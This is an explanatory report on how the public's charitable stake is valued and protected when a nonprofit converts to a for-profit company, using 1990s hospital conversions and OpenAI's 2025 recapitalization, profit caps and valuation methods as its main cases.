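# Valuing and protecting the public's stake when a nonprofit AI lab becomes a for-profit company

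## Why a converting charity owes the public its value

A nonprofit conversion moves a nonprofit's business into a company that can pay profits to investors. Most American experience with conversions comes from hospitals and health insurers. *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (1997), a study by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reports that national surveys counted about 192 nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit between 1990 and 1996. In October 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, completed a far larger conversion.

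Nonprofits usually convert to raise capital. A nonprofit can borrow money and accept gifts, but it cannot sell shares because nobody can own it. Hospitals in the 1990s wanted money for information systems and for networks that would bring in patients, and OpenAI wanted it for computing power. US law generally allows a charity to convert, provided that investors do not get its property for less than it is worth. The charitable stake consists of the assets, income rights and control that the charity holds for its charitable purpose and not for any owner. The hard questions are how much that stake is worth and what form it should take after the conversion.

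### An organization without owners

A nonprofit corporation may earn more than it spends, but it may not distribute any part of its income to its members, directors or officers, according to the definition in the law-review article *The Conversion Conundrum* (1997). Although it can pay salaries, it has no shareholders to receive dividends.

A charity is also bound to a purpose. California's courts interpret "charitable purpose" broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, to include education, health, relief of poverty and much else that benefits a community. Founders can choose from a wide range of purposes at the start but have very little freedom to change the purpose later. If the directors of a California charity no longer want to run it, they may dissolve it, but they cannot take back its assets, which must go to another nonprofit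 with the same or similar purposes.

A converting charity owes the public its value partly because of the tax benefits it received. Charities pay no income tax on most of what they do, and many hospitals could also borrow cheaply through tax-exempt bonds. GAO describes their assets as often viewed as held in public trust in exchange for these benefits. The other reason is trust law. When a charity accepts assets, California courts treat it as though a donor had expressly limited their use to the charity's declared purposes. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to intervene at OpenAI, cites the leading cases. The petition is an advocate's document, but on this point it relies on state supreme court decisions going back to 1953. Its signatories also note that OpenAI's leaders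 have never contested that the nonprofit's assets are dedicated to charity.

The two reasons lead to very different sums. If the tax bargain were the only reason, a converting charity might settle its debt by repaying the taxes it had avoided, with interest. Under the trust reasoning, it owes what the dedicated assets are worth now. A charity that turned $100 million of gifts into a $10 billion business holds the whole business for its purpose, and refunding the gifts would leave almost all of the value in private hands. Regulators have followed the trust reasoning. In the 1990s, two consumer groups drafted a model conversion law that, according to GAO's summary, called for a charitable trust equal to the nonprofit's full fair market value.

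In its guide to valuing donated property, the IRS (2025), the federal tax agency, uses the standard definition of fair market value, which is the price on which a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree, with neither forced to deal and both reasonably informed of the relevant facts. In a conversion, a charity that sells a hospital at its fair market value of $100 million has only changed the form of its property. If it accepts $70 million, it has given $30 million to the buyer's shareholders, a transfer it could never lawfully make as a dividend.

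The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reports a concern from critics of OpenAI's plans that letting charities convert cheaply would give startups an incentive to use the tax advantages of charity while they are risky and poor, then turn commercial once they have something to sell. Meta made much the same argument to California's attorney general, and the argument holds even though Meta competes with OpenAI.

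### Why the attorney general enforces the rule

Shareholders who think their company is selling itself too cheaply can vote against the deal or sue. A charity's beneficiaries are in a weaker position. They are a class of people "indefinite as to numbers and individuals", a phrase the *Petition for Attorney General Action* quotes from a California case, and an ordinary member of the public generally has no standing to sue a charity over its assets. OpenAI's stated beneficiary is all of humanity, which makes the difficulty about as great as it could be.

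The law therefore gives the task to a public official. California's *Government Code section 12598* makes the state's attorney general primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets, with the power to investigate transactions, demand documents and sworn testimony, and go to court. Other states rely on their nonprofit corporation laws or on older judge-made law. The federal tax authorities play a smaller part. Until 1996 their only remedy was to revoke a charity's tax exemption, and according to *The Conversion Conundrum*, they rarely did so because the penalty was so severe.

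Attorneys general vary a good deal in how they use this authority. GAO studied 14 hospital conversions in six states and found that attorneys general had reviewed nine. Louisiana's attorney general had no power to review such deals until the legislature granted it in 1997. In Tennessee, the foundation that received the money from the sale of Goodlark Regional Medical Center had agreed to buy a nuclear laboratory for the hospital's new for-profit owner, but the attorney general forbade the purchase as a conflict of interest. California's attorney general accepted the price of the Good Samaritan Health System as fair but still negotiated over the use of the proceeds, part of which went to medical care for the poor of Santa Clara County. By August 1997, 24 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws addressing conversions, most of them in the previous few years.

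OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two of these officials because it is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California. Delaware law governs its internal affairs, such as its bylaws and board meetings. The petitioners argued that California had the stronger claim over the assets because the nonprofit had built them up there. But the two states' attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI together in 2025, and Delaware's attorney general thanked the California office for its partnership (Delaware News, 2025).

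### The forms a conversion can take

In a sale of assets, the most common form of conversion among hospitals, the charity sells its buildings, name and accounts to a company for cash, stock or notes. It pays its debts out of the sale price and keeps only what remains. The Retreat Hospital in Virginia sold for $17 million and had nothing left after paying its creditors.

In a joint venture, the charity keeps part of the business. GAO gives the example of an 80/20 arrangement, in which the charity contributes its hospital to a new for-profit partnership and receives cash equal to 80 percent of the hospital's value plus a 20 percent interest in the venture. Tulane University did this in 1995 with Columbia/HCA, then one of the largest hospital companies in the country. The venture paid $165 million for Tulane's hospital, and the university put $33 million (20 percent) back in for its share and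 kept $132 million in cash.

The retained share is the risky part, because a minority stake is worth less than its proportion of the company's value if the holder cannot make the company pay out profits. Hilton Head Hospital in South Carolina made a smaller deal of the same kind, at about $31 million, and initially kept about $25 million in cash. Its foundation later gave up its 20 percent interest, partly because it could not get the venture to pay out any of the profits it had earned.

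A merger combines the charity's business with another company, and the charity or a successor foundation receives cash or shares in return. *Health legacy foundations* (2014), a census of the charities endowed by such deals, also lists leases and other restructurings.

Recapitalization matters most here because OpenAI used it. The business stays where it is, and everyone with a claim on it exchanges that claim for new shares. Suppose a nonprofit controls a company and has a right to its profits once the investors have received a fixed amount. In the recapitalization, it gives up that right for 30 percent of the new shares. If the right was worth 40 percent of the company, a tenth of the company has passed from the charity to the investors, although no money has changed hands and no outside bidder has named a price. A cash sale at least produces a figure that others can compare with rival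 bids. In an exchange of claims, what the charity receives depends on the exchange ratio, and outsiders may have little to check it against. The closest case among the hospitals GAO studied was Arlington in Virginia, where Columbia/HCA contributed three of its own hospitals instead of cash. Arlington received $8 million to even out the difference, and the officials involved would not disclose what the three hospitals were worth.

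### Conversion foundations and the doctrine of cy pres

When a charity sells its hospital, the value usually goes to a conversion foundation, a grant-making charity set up to receive it. Grantmakers In Health's *Update from the Field* (2021), a count by an association of health funders, found 303 of these foundations in the United States, with almost $40 billion in assets in 2018. Half held less than about $54 million. Nine held more than $1 billion, and the largest was the California Endowment, with $3.8 billion. These figures overstate the number of true conversions, since the association also counts foundations that arose when one nonprofit sold to another, but they still show that the duty has had real consequences. Insurers matter out of proportion to their number. In the earlier census, *Health legacy foundations*, those formed from health plans held $222 million on average, compared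 with about $65 million for those formed from hospitals and other care facilities.

Such a foundation's permitted spending depends on the charity's original purpose, under a doctrine called cy pres (from the Norman French for "as near as possible"). If it becomes impossible to use a charitable trust's assets as first intended, the trustees must show this to a judge and propose a new purpose as close to the original as they can find. GAO notes that lawyers disagree about whether a charitable corporation, as opposed to a trust, needs this kind of court approval before it converts. But federal law and most state laws require the proceeds to stay in charitable use.

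Converted charities' money has sometimes gone to purposes quite far from the original ones. The Tennessee foundation that had wanted to buy the nuclear laboratory spent part of its hospital money on an aerospace program and a center for arts, education and technology. Many results have been looser than the doctrine requires, so a charity with an unusual purpose cannot rely on it alone.

### OpenAI from 2015 to December 2024

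OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its certificate of incorporation, quoted in the *Petition for Attorney General Action*, made its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes and barred any of its income or assets from benefiting a private person. Its specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public benefit. In its application for tax exemption the next year, the lab said it aimed to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI (2024) reports raising $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from cofounder Elon Musk. Google and Microsoft's cloud businesses each added $50 million or more in computing credits and discounts.

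By 2019 the lab's leaders had concluded that donations would never be enough. They estimated they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They created a for-profit subsidiary, capped what its investors and employees could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The subsidiary first raised a little over $100 million, then $1 billion from Microsoft.

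Most of the nonprofit's staff, research and computing resources went into that subsidiary. The petitioners argue that this was a transfer of charitable assets, that OpenAI should have reported it to California's attorney general, and that it would have been clearly illegal if the nonprofit had not kept control. If they are right, control was a large part of what the charity got in return for its research, and any account of what the charity owned should include it.

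In 2020 the nonprofit rewrote its purpose, committing itself to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and dropping its earlier aim of releasing technology as open source where applicable. The petitioners call this an unlawful diversion of assets gathered under the old wording. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The nonprofit kept its legal power, but the episode gave good reason to doubt how freely it could use that power.

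Investors pressed for a full conversion. A $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 reportedly gave OpenAI two years to become a for-profit business, or the money would turn into debt. On December 6 the California attorney general's office wrote to ask OpenAI how it planned to transfer the nonprofit's assets and what they were worth. Three weeks later OpenAI published its plan. The subsidiary would become a Delaware public benefit corporation, or PBC, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. (California uses the same name for an ordinary charity.) The nonprofit would receive shares at a valuation set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

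OpenAI's plan said that the PBC "will run and control OpenAI's operations and business", which is hard to reconcile with The Markup's report that OpenAI had stopped short of announcing a transfer of control. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have become a rich shareholder with a grants program.

Even at a perfect price, the plan might not have honored the charitable purpose. A hospital charity that sells its hospital can pay for care elsewhere, so money is a fair substitute for what it gave up. But OpenAI's purpose concerns how one particular technology turns out. Not For Private Gain, a coalition opposed to the plan, argued in *An Open Letter* that the nonprofit's control over the development of AGI was so important to its mission that removing it would breach the duty owed to the beneficiaries. The coalition later pointed out that the charitable work proposed in December 2024 had no explicit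 connection to AI safety.

OpenAI argued that investors at the scale it needed wanted ordinary shares, and that without their money the nonprofit might have ended up controlling a lab that no longer mattered much. That is a serious argument for issuing ordinary shares but a weaker one for ending the nonprofit's control. Cy pres gives little support for ending that control, since nothing had made the original purpose impossible. What happened later also suggests that OpenAI could do the first without the second. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company became a PBC in a recapitalization completed in October 2025, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

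### Which labs owe anything

The duty depends on where a lab's assets came from, not on whether it has a public-spirited mission. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation with a stated public mission, and it has a trust with the power to elect directors. But Anthropic has been a for-profit company since its founding, and its money came from investors who expected a return. If its shareholders and trustees weakened the mission, they might break promises or even contracts, but there would be no charitable assets for an attorney general to value. The California Department of Justice makes the same distinction for the state's own for-profit benefit corporations, which are accountable to their shareholders and are not subject to the closer public oversight that charities receive.

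A charitable duty can cover some of a company's assets and not others. In California, anyone who solicits money for a charitable purpose is accountable for that money, whatever their legal form. A commercial lab that raised donations for safety research would therefore hold those donations in trust, but not the rest of its business. A nonprofit institute that moved its models and staff into a startup would face the full question that OpenAI faced, even if nobody involved called the move a conversion.

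## What OpenAI's nonprofit held before the deal

By 2025 almost all of OpenAI's research and business took place in its for-profit subsidiary. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March of that year. He was testifying at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The nonprofit's wealth lay in its legal rights over the subsidiary. Some entitled it to money, and others gave it powers it could use even at investors' expense.

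### The nonprofit's rights, one by one

OpenAI's lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a May 15 letter to California's attorney general, that the charitable assets were mainly two interests in the for-profit. The nonprofit had received a capped stake in 2019 in exchange for assets it moved into the subsidiary. It also held the residual claim, the right to all profits remaining after investors and employees had reached their caps. The lawyers wrote that the capped stake equaled the fair market value of the transferred assets, as determined by an independent valuation. They gave no figure and did not name the appraiser, so outsiders cannot check whether the charity got a fair price for its first three years of research.

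The nonprofit also controlled the for-profit, through a small company it wholly owned, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The nonprofit's board could therefore manage the business directly, not just choose who managed it. But Microsoft's first investment limited this control. Court exhibits that GeekWire reviewed show that "Major Decisions", including changes of structure, payouts and mergers, needed the approval of limited partners who had put in most of the money. Microsoft had put in 85 percent, so the nonprofit could not restructure the company without Microsoft's consent.

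Several observers doubted that the board could use even the powers it had. The consumer group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit had taken effective control of the nonprofit. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* cited Sam Altman's return in 2023 as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its commitments. These doubts matter for a valuation because a buyer of the nonprofit's control would have faced the same employees and dominant investor.

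A third right concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's own description of its structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, gave the nonprofit's board the power to decide when OpenAI had attained AGI, and excluded AGI from Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms. Because a declaration by the board would have cut OpenAI's largest commercial partner off from its most valuable technology, the nonprofit had leverage over Microsoft long before any such system existed. Not For Private Gain went further and described a commitment that AGI would belong exclusively to the nonprofit. The license exclusion alone does not establish that, since it leaves open which OpenAI entity would own AGI. Fortune reported that the October 2025 deal moved the verification of AGI to an independent panel and let Microsoft keep access to OpenAI's models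 through 2032, even if they reach AGI.

The nonprofit's ownership of intellectual property is the least clear of its holdings. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, it told the IRS that it intended to keep ownership of whatever it developed (Beaty 2024, *The Ultimate Objective Is to Make AI Self-Aware & Autonomous*). Three years later it transferred "certain assets" to the subsidiary, and OpenAI's lawyers did not specify which. If those assets included the early research, the nonprofit's capped stake was payment for it, and an appraiser who counted both would count the same value twice. If the nonprofit only licensed its research, the research was a separate asset. According to the Piedmont Exedra, a California newspaper that covered the trial, Microsoft had also acquired an exclusive license to sell products built on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the right to sell such products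 itself.

Finally, the investors had agreed to put the mission first. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of the companies in the group, provides that the company's duties to the mission and to OpenAI's charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The company could reinvest all its cash and never pay its members. When it created the capped-profit structure, OpenAI (2019) also announced that only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees. These terms protected the mission, but they made everyone's right to income less certain, including the nonprofit's.

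### Who was paid first

OpenAI's 2019 announcement is the main public document on the profit caps. Each investor negotiated a cap in advance, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. Returns for the first round of investors were capped at 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds as the risk fell.

The well-known 100-fold cap accounted for a fairly small part of the money that investors could collect before the nonprofit. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors' returns were capped at a little over $10 billion. Later investors accepted lower multiples on far larger sums. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". OpenAI did not publish what each investor had negotiated.

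The fullest account of the order of payment is a press report. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, described documents that Fortune had seen about Microsoft's $10 billion investment of that January. Profits would go out in this order:

1. OpenAI's first investors would recover the money they had put in.
2. Microsoft would take 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.
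3. Microsoft's share would drop to 49 percent until it had earned a profit of $92 billion. Other investors and employees would also take 49 percent, until they had earned about $150 billion.
4. As these caps were reached, the shares would revert to the nonprofit.

That left 2 percent for the nonprofit during the third step. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* describes the nonprofit as entitled to nothing for years and to no more than 2 percent for the foreseeable future after that. The table below shows what the reported terms imply once the first investors have their money back. It assumes the company pays out all its profits, the caps stay fixed and no new investors join.

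| Total profits paid out | Microsoft | Other investors and employees | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $17 billion | 75% | Split of the other 25% not reported | Nothing, according to the petition |
| Next $188 billion | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Next $118 billion | Cap reached | 49% | 51% |
| Everything after about $323 billion | Cap reached | Cap reached | 100% |

Under these terms, the nonprofit would have received about $64 billion of the first $323 billion, nearly all of it after Microsoft reached its cap.

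Evidence from the 2026 trial confirmed part of Kahn's account. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion, about seven times the investment, which fits Altman's "single digits". The sources disagree on what the $92 billion covers. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes it as a target, Kahn treats it as a ceiling on profit, and The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) adds the original $13 billion on top. Only the press report supports the figure of $150 billion for everyone else.

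The memo also confirmed that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year, which The Information had reported in 2023 but OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge at the time. According to testimony, a footnote in the memo had the increases starting in 2025. Four increases would raise the $92 billion cap to about $191 billion. The petitioners cite internal projections in which OpenAI made no profit until 2029, so the cap could have doubled before Microsoft received any profit.

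If the increase applied to the whole cap, the next increase would have added another $38 billion. With Microsoft receiving 49 percent of the profit paid out, OpenAI would have had to pay out about $78 billion that year to keep Microsoft from falling further short of its cap. Even if OpenAI was very profitable, Microsoft might never have reached the cap unless OpenAI grew quickly enough. The trial evidence concerns Microsoft's cap and does not show whether every other investor's cap rose in the same way.

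### Whether the residual claim was worth anything

The value of the nonprofit's claim depended almost entirely on how successful OpenAI became. With the caps fixed at their 2023 level, the nonprofit would have collected less than $2 billion of the first $100 billion in profits. If profits had reached $2 trillion, it would have collected about $1.7 trillion, or 87 percent. Two arguments made by OpenAI's critics can therefore both be right, though they seem to conflict. The petitioners called the 100-fold cap "preposterously high" and argued that it deprived the nonprofit of the benefits of its own assets. Not For Private Gain stressed how much the profits above the caps, and AGI itself, could be worth.

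A lab that expects to transform the economy cannot easily dismiss the second case. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and employees. It was telling investors that nearly all the money from great success would go to the nonprofit.

In a July 2019 email that became a court exhibit, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Musk made a similar point at the trial when OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of his earlier testimony that capped profits were acceptable. He answered that it "depends on how high the cap is", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

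There were other reasons to put a lower value on the nonprofit's claim to the remaining profits. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, and every new funding round could add investors who would be paid before the nonprofit. The terms could also change, as they did when the 20 percent increase moved possible future profits from the nonprofit to investors. The nonprofit was legally in charge at the time, and OpenAI has not said publicly what, if anything, the nonprofit received in return.

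Still, investors behaved as though the caps might cost them money. They made some of their funding conditional on a new structure, and the recapitalization removed Microsoft's cap completely. It also removed the cap on employees' profit units, according to the National Law Review. The most plausible reading is that investors saw some chance of very large profits and wanted to keep them, since it would have been strange to bargain over a cap that nobody expected to reach. Some may simply have wanted ordinary shares that they could understand and sell.

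The trial did not produce an agreed figure. One of Musk's experts, Schizer, testified that OpenAI had treated its nonprofit unfairly in its transactions. John Coates of Harvard Law School, testifying for OpenAI, replied that some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them, according to Local News Matters. Coates also argued that without outside investment, the nonprofit would have owned a larger share of a much smaller company. That is a good defense of raising money in 2019 and 2023, but it does not establish what the residual claim was worth in 2025, after the outside money had come in and the company had grown. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman and that Musk said he would appeal.

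### OpenAI's defense of the change

OpenAI sent its May 2025 letter ten days after abandoning its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It still argued mainly that it needed investors who wanted ordinary shares. Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI that year and Meta up to $65 billion, while Musk's company, xAI, had raised more than $12 billion. OpenAI's lawyers added that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because OpenAI didn't offer such shares, and that those who did invest had demanded that it change its structure soon. If OpenAI fell behind, they argued, AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission.

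The claim about reluctant investors is hard to assess. The newsletter article *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025) points out that Bloomberg had reported that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, since a round can attract more money than it needs even if many people turn it down. The investors' conditions are better evidence for OpenAI. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion if the restructuring failed. But those conditions show only that investors wanted ordinary shares, not how many of those shares the nonprofit should have received for giving up its claim.

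OpenAI's public announcement of May 5 gave a different reason for dropping the caps. In a passage quoted in Mint, the company wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This argument partly undermines itself. Strong competition should hold down profits and make investors less likely to reach their caps, which would lower the value of the nonprofit's claim. But the caps would then cost investors very little, so investors should not have needed much persuading to keep them.

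The lawyers also argued that the nonprofit would gain "more immediate access to capital". This was a reasonable point, because shares can be sold to fund a grants program, while a residual claim might pay nothing for a decade or more. A charity may reasonably prefer a smaller and safer sum. Whether the trade was fair depends on how much smaller that sum was, and the letter contained no valuation of what the nonprofit gave up or what it received.

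OpenAI rejected the petitioners' request for a valuation, saying it assumed a change of control that would not occur. It insisted that the recapitalization was neither a sale nor a conversion, and that the 1990s health cases did not apply because California had relied on statutes specific to health facilities. This is the weakest part of the letter, because OpenAI had just described the capped and residual stakes as the nonprofit's principal charitable assets and was proposing to exchange both for shares. Even if control had not changed, the nonprofit would have been giving up its main income rights. The duty to get fair value for them comes from general charity law, not the health statutes.

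OpenAI promised the nonprofit substantial powers over the new company. The nonprofit alone would appoint the directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. But the lawyers also acknowledged that the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others, whereas the mission came first under the old agreement. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain called the new powers "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit had. The same newsletter article reports that legal scholars found no case in which a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its mission.

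California's attorney general later restored part of the old rule. The California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), which set the state's terms for not opposing the deal, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important concession the two attorneys general obtained. It would have been unnecessary if the structure in the May letter had already kept the mission first.

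### Whether control for a mission has a price

In ordinary business, buyers pay extra for shares or rights that give them power over a company. They pay this control premium because they expect to run the company more profitably or use it for their own purposes. In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Altman rejected the offer at once, but the petitioners reported that people saw it as the minimum value of the charitable assets.

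Musk's $97.4 billion bid is some evidence that control was worth a great deal to somebody, but it is a poor measure of how much. OpenAI called the bid a sham and a "gambit" to disrupt its fundraising. Musk did own a competitor, and his lawyers had said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. A rival may also pay extra for the damage a purchase would do to the seller's business, so the offer may be higher than a neutral buyer's would be. And because the offer covered all of the nonprofit's assets, we can't tell how much of it was for control and how much was for the residual claim.

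The opposing view is that a charity like OpenAI's cannot treat its control as an asset for sale, because exercising that control is how it carries out its purpose. The best example comes from OpenAI's charter. In 2019 the company repeated that it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors received little or nothing. A board that used its control this way might destroy billions of dollars of shareholder value while doing exactly what the charity was set up to do. A profit-seeking buyer would pay for control to avoid such a merger, not to carry one out.

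So the market price of control measures what investors would gain if the nonprofit's power over them disappeared, not what the mission would lose. The mission's loss might be far greater, or it might be small if the board would never have dared to use that power, and appraisers have no way to tell which. SoftBank's finance chief said of the May plan that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed", even though the nonprofit was now to keep control. SoftBank may have cared only about the caps, or it may not have expected the nonprofit to use its control against investors.

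The second view is more convincing on whether OpenAI's nonprofit should have sold its control outright, since $97.4 billion could not have bought it the same authority over another leading lab. But putting a price on control is still useful. In October 2025 the nonprofit kept the power to appoint directors but gave up direct management and the final say over when AGI had arrived. Investors gained from both changes. A charity that gives up such powers should at least be paid what they are worth to the other side of the deal, even if the payment cannot make up for the harm to its mission.

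## How an appraiser would put a price on the stake

Appraisers value a charity as they would any other business. They estimate what it will earn, compare it with similar businesses that have sold, or work out what it would cost to replace. GAO found these methods in use at the 14 converting hospitals it studied. They work fairly well for a hospital, which has years of accounts and many similar hospitals to compare it with, but badly for OpenAI's nonprofit, whose main financial asset was a claim on profits so large that they might never exist.

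### The three methods in a hospital sale

The income method starts from the cash that a business will produce. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the appraiser divides each year's cash flow by (1 + r) once for every year of waiting:

Value = CF₁/(1+r) + CF₂/(1+r)² + … + CFₙ/(1+r)ⁿ + TV/(1+r)ⁿ

CF is the cash flow in a given year, and r is the yearly return that investors require for taking the risk. TV, the terminal value, is what the business will be worth when the forecast ends. For example, suppose a hypothetical hospital will produce $6 million a year after taxes and new equipment, and a buyer requires a yearly return of 10 percent. Ten years of that cash are worth $36.9 million today. A terminal value of $60 million adds $23.1 million today, for a total of $60 million. If the buyer required 8 percent, the total would be about $68 million, and at 12 percent it would be about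 $53 million.

Sloan, Taylor and Conover (2000), in *Hospital Conversions*, reversed this calculation for ten hospitals in North and South Carolina, using the price to work out the buyer's likely rate of return. By their test, a price is normally fair if that return equals the buyer's cost of capital. Someone who paid $45 million for the invented hospital and collected $6 million a year indefinitely would earn 13.3 percent, well above the required 10 percent, so the charity would have sold for too little. Even with hospitals, the researchers had to guess a good deal, because they assumed horizons of 20 or 30 years for outright purchases and had no post-conversion results for eight of the ten hospitals.

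As a shortcut, bankers often multiply a hospital's earnings over the past year before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) by a number that reflects its prospects and risks. In six of GAO's cases the multiples ran from 5 to 10, and 6 was the common figure for an independent nonprofit hospital. If the invented hospital has an EBITDA of $10 million, a multiple of 6 values it at $60 million, and the range of 5 to 10 runs from $50 million to $100 million. Sloan and colleagues call such rules of thumb "quite imprecise", which seems fair when a difference of one in the multiple is worth $10 million to the charity.

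The market method takes the multiple from publicly traded hospital chains or from similar hospitals that sold recently. Stout, a valuation firm, writes that a decade of frequent hospital deals has given appraisers many sale prices to work from.

The cost method adds up the cost of replacing the buildings, equipment, licenses and contracts, then subtracts wear, obsolescence and debts. According to Stout, appraisers value a hospital by its assets mainly when the other methods give a figure below what its property would sell for. They can easily overvalue a hospital this way, because a building with no other use is not worth its construction cost if the hospital inside it loses money.

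Eight of the hospitals GAO studied disclosed their estimates, and seven sold for more than the top of the estimated range. John Randolph Medical Center in Virginia was estimated to be worth $37 million and sold for $53 million. GAO cautions against judging who overpaid from this comparison, since the estimates were often only a starting point for negotiation. Still, the gaps give some idea of how imprecise these methods are, even for an ordinary business with steady income.

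### Where the methods fail for an AI lab

An appraiser can't use an earnings multiple for OpenAI because the company loses money. Six times its 2024 loss of $5 billion is minus $30 billion, yet investors valued the company at $157 billion that year. An appraiser could use a multiple of revenue instead. The $157 billion valuation was about 42 times OpenAI's 2024 revenue, but that multiple only reflects how much growth investors were hoping for.

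A discounted cash flow analysis can handle early losses, but nearly all of the value then comes from the terminal value. Suppose an appraiser expects a lab to be worth $1 trillion in ten years. That is worth $386 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent, $162 billion at 20 percent and $73 billion at 30 percent. For a company that has never made a profit, an appraiser could argue for any rate in that range.

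The market method needs comparable companies, and there are few. The AI work of Google and Meta sits inside much larger businesses and has no separate share price. The closest match is Anthropic, which announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had submitted a draft registration for a public offering (Anthropic, 2026). That valuation came too late for OpenAI's deal in October 2025. It also depends on the same guesses about the future of AI, so it cannot serve as an independent check on them. And because Anthropic has no nonprofit entitled to the profits above a cap, its share price might help an appraiser value OpenAI as a whole, but not decide how to divide that value.

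The cost method would leave out most of what the charity achieved. In a court filing against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) said its early work on the video game Dota showed that more computing power kept producing better results. OpenAI had no for-profit arm at that time. Much of the company's later value rests on that finding, yet repeating it now would cost very little. OpenAI also stated that training GPT-4 took nearly 1.2 million times as much computing power as training GPT-1, released in 2018. An appraiser who priced the nonprofit's research at the cost of redoing it would therefore reach a tiny figure, close to the refund of the original gifts that trust law treats as inadequate.

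Soon after the October 2024 funding round, Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Its best clue was a tax filing in which OpenAI reported no "controlled entities". Rose Chan Loui of UCLA Law took this to mean that the nonprofit was probably entitled to no more than half of future profits, which would cap its share at $78.5 billion. Her reading is reasonable, but a single percentage poorly describes a claim that would pay almost nothing in most scenarios and most of the profits in a few.

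### Valuing the claim by scenarios

An appraiser can value such a claim by listing possible outcomes, working out who would receive what in each, and weighting the results by their probabilities. In one invented example, investors can receive at most $450 billion in total, and the nonprofit takes the rest. The lab will have $50 billion, $500 billion or $5,000 billion to distribute over its lifetime.

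| Lifetime value | Investors receive | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50bn | $50bn | Nothing |
| $500bn | $450bn | $50bn |
| $5,000bn | $450bn | $4,550bn |

The next table weights these payments by three sets of probabilities. In the middle row, the nonprofit's expected payment is 30 percent of $50 billion plus 1 percent of $4,550 billion, or $60.5 billion.

| Chance of $50bn / $500bn / $5,000bn | Expected total | Investors | Nonprofit | Nonprofit's share |
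|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% / 0% | $185bn | $170bn | $15bn | 8% |
| 69% / 30% / 1% | $234.5bn | $174bn | $60.5bn | 26% |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | $680bn | $210bn | $470bn | 69% |

Moving one percentage point of probability from the worst outcome to the best quadruples the nonprofit's expected payment. If the best outcome has a little under a 4 percent chance, the nonprofit's claim is worth half the company. The appraisal therefore depends on one probability that nobody can observe. Appraisers have no set of past labs from which to estimate it, and the eventual outcome would not reveal it either, since the lab will most likely turn out to be ordinary whether the chance was 1 percent or 10 percent.

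The investors' expected payment rises only from $170 billion to $174 billion between the first two rows. People who buy capped shares have little reason to care how likely the best outcome is, because nearly all the money from it goes to someone else. So even in a well-informed market, the price of capped shares would give an appraiser almost no information about that probability, which is the number that matters most to the nonprofit.

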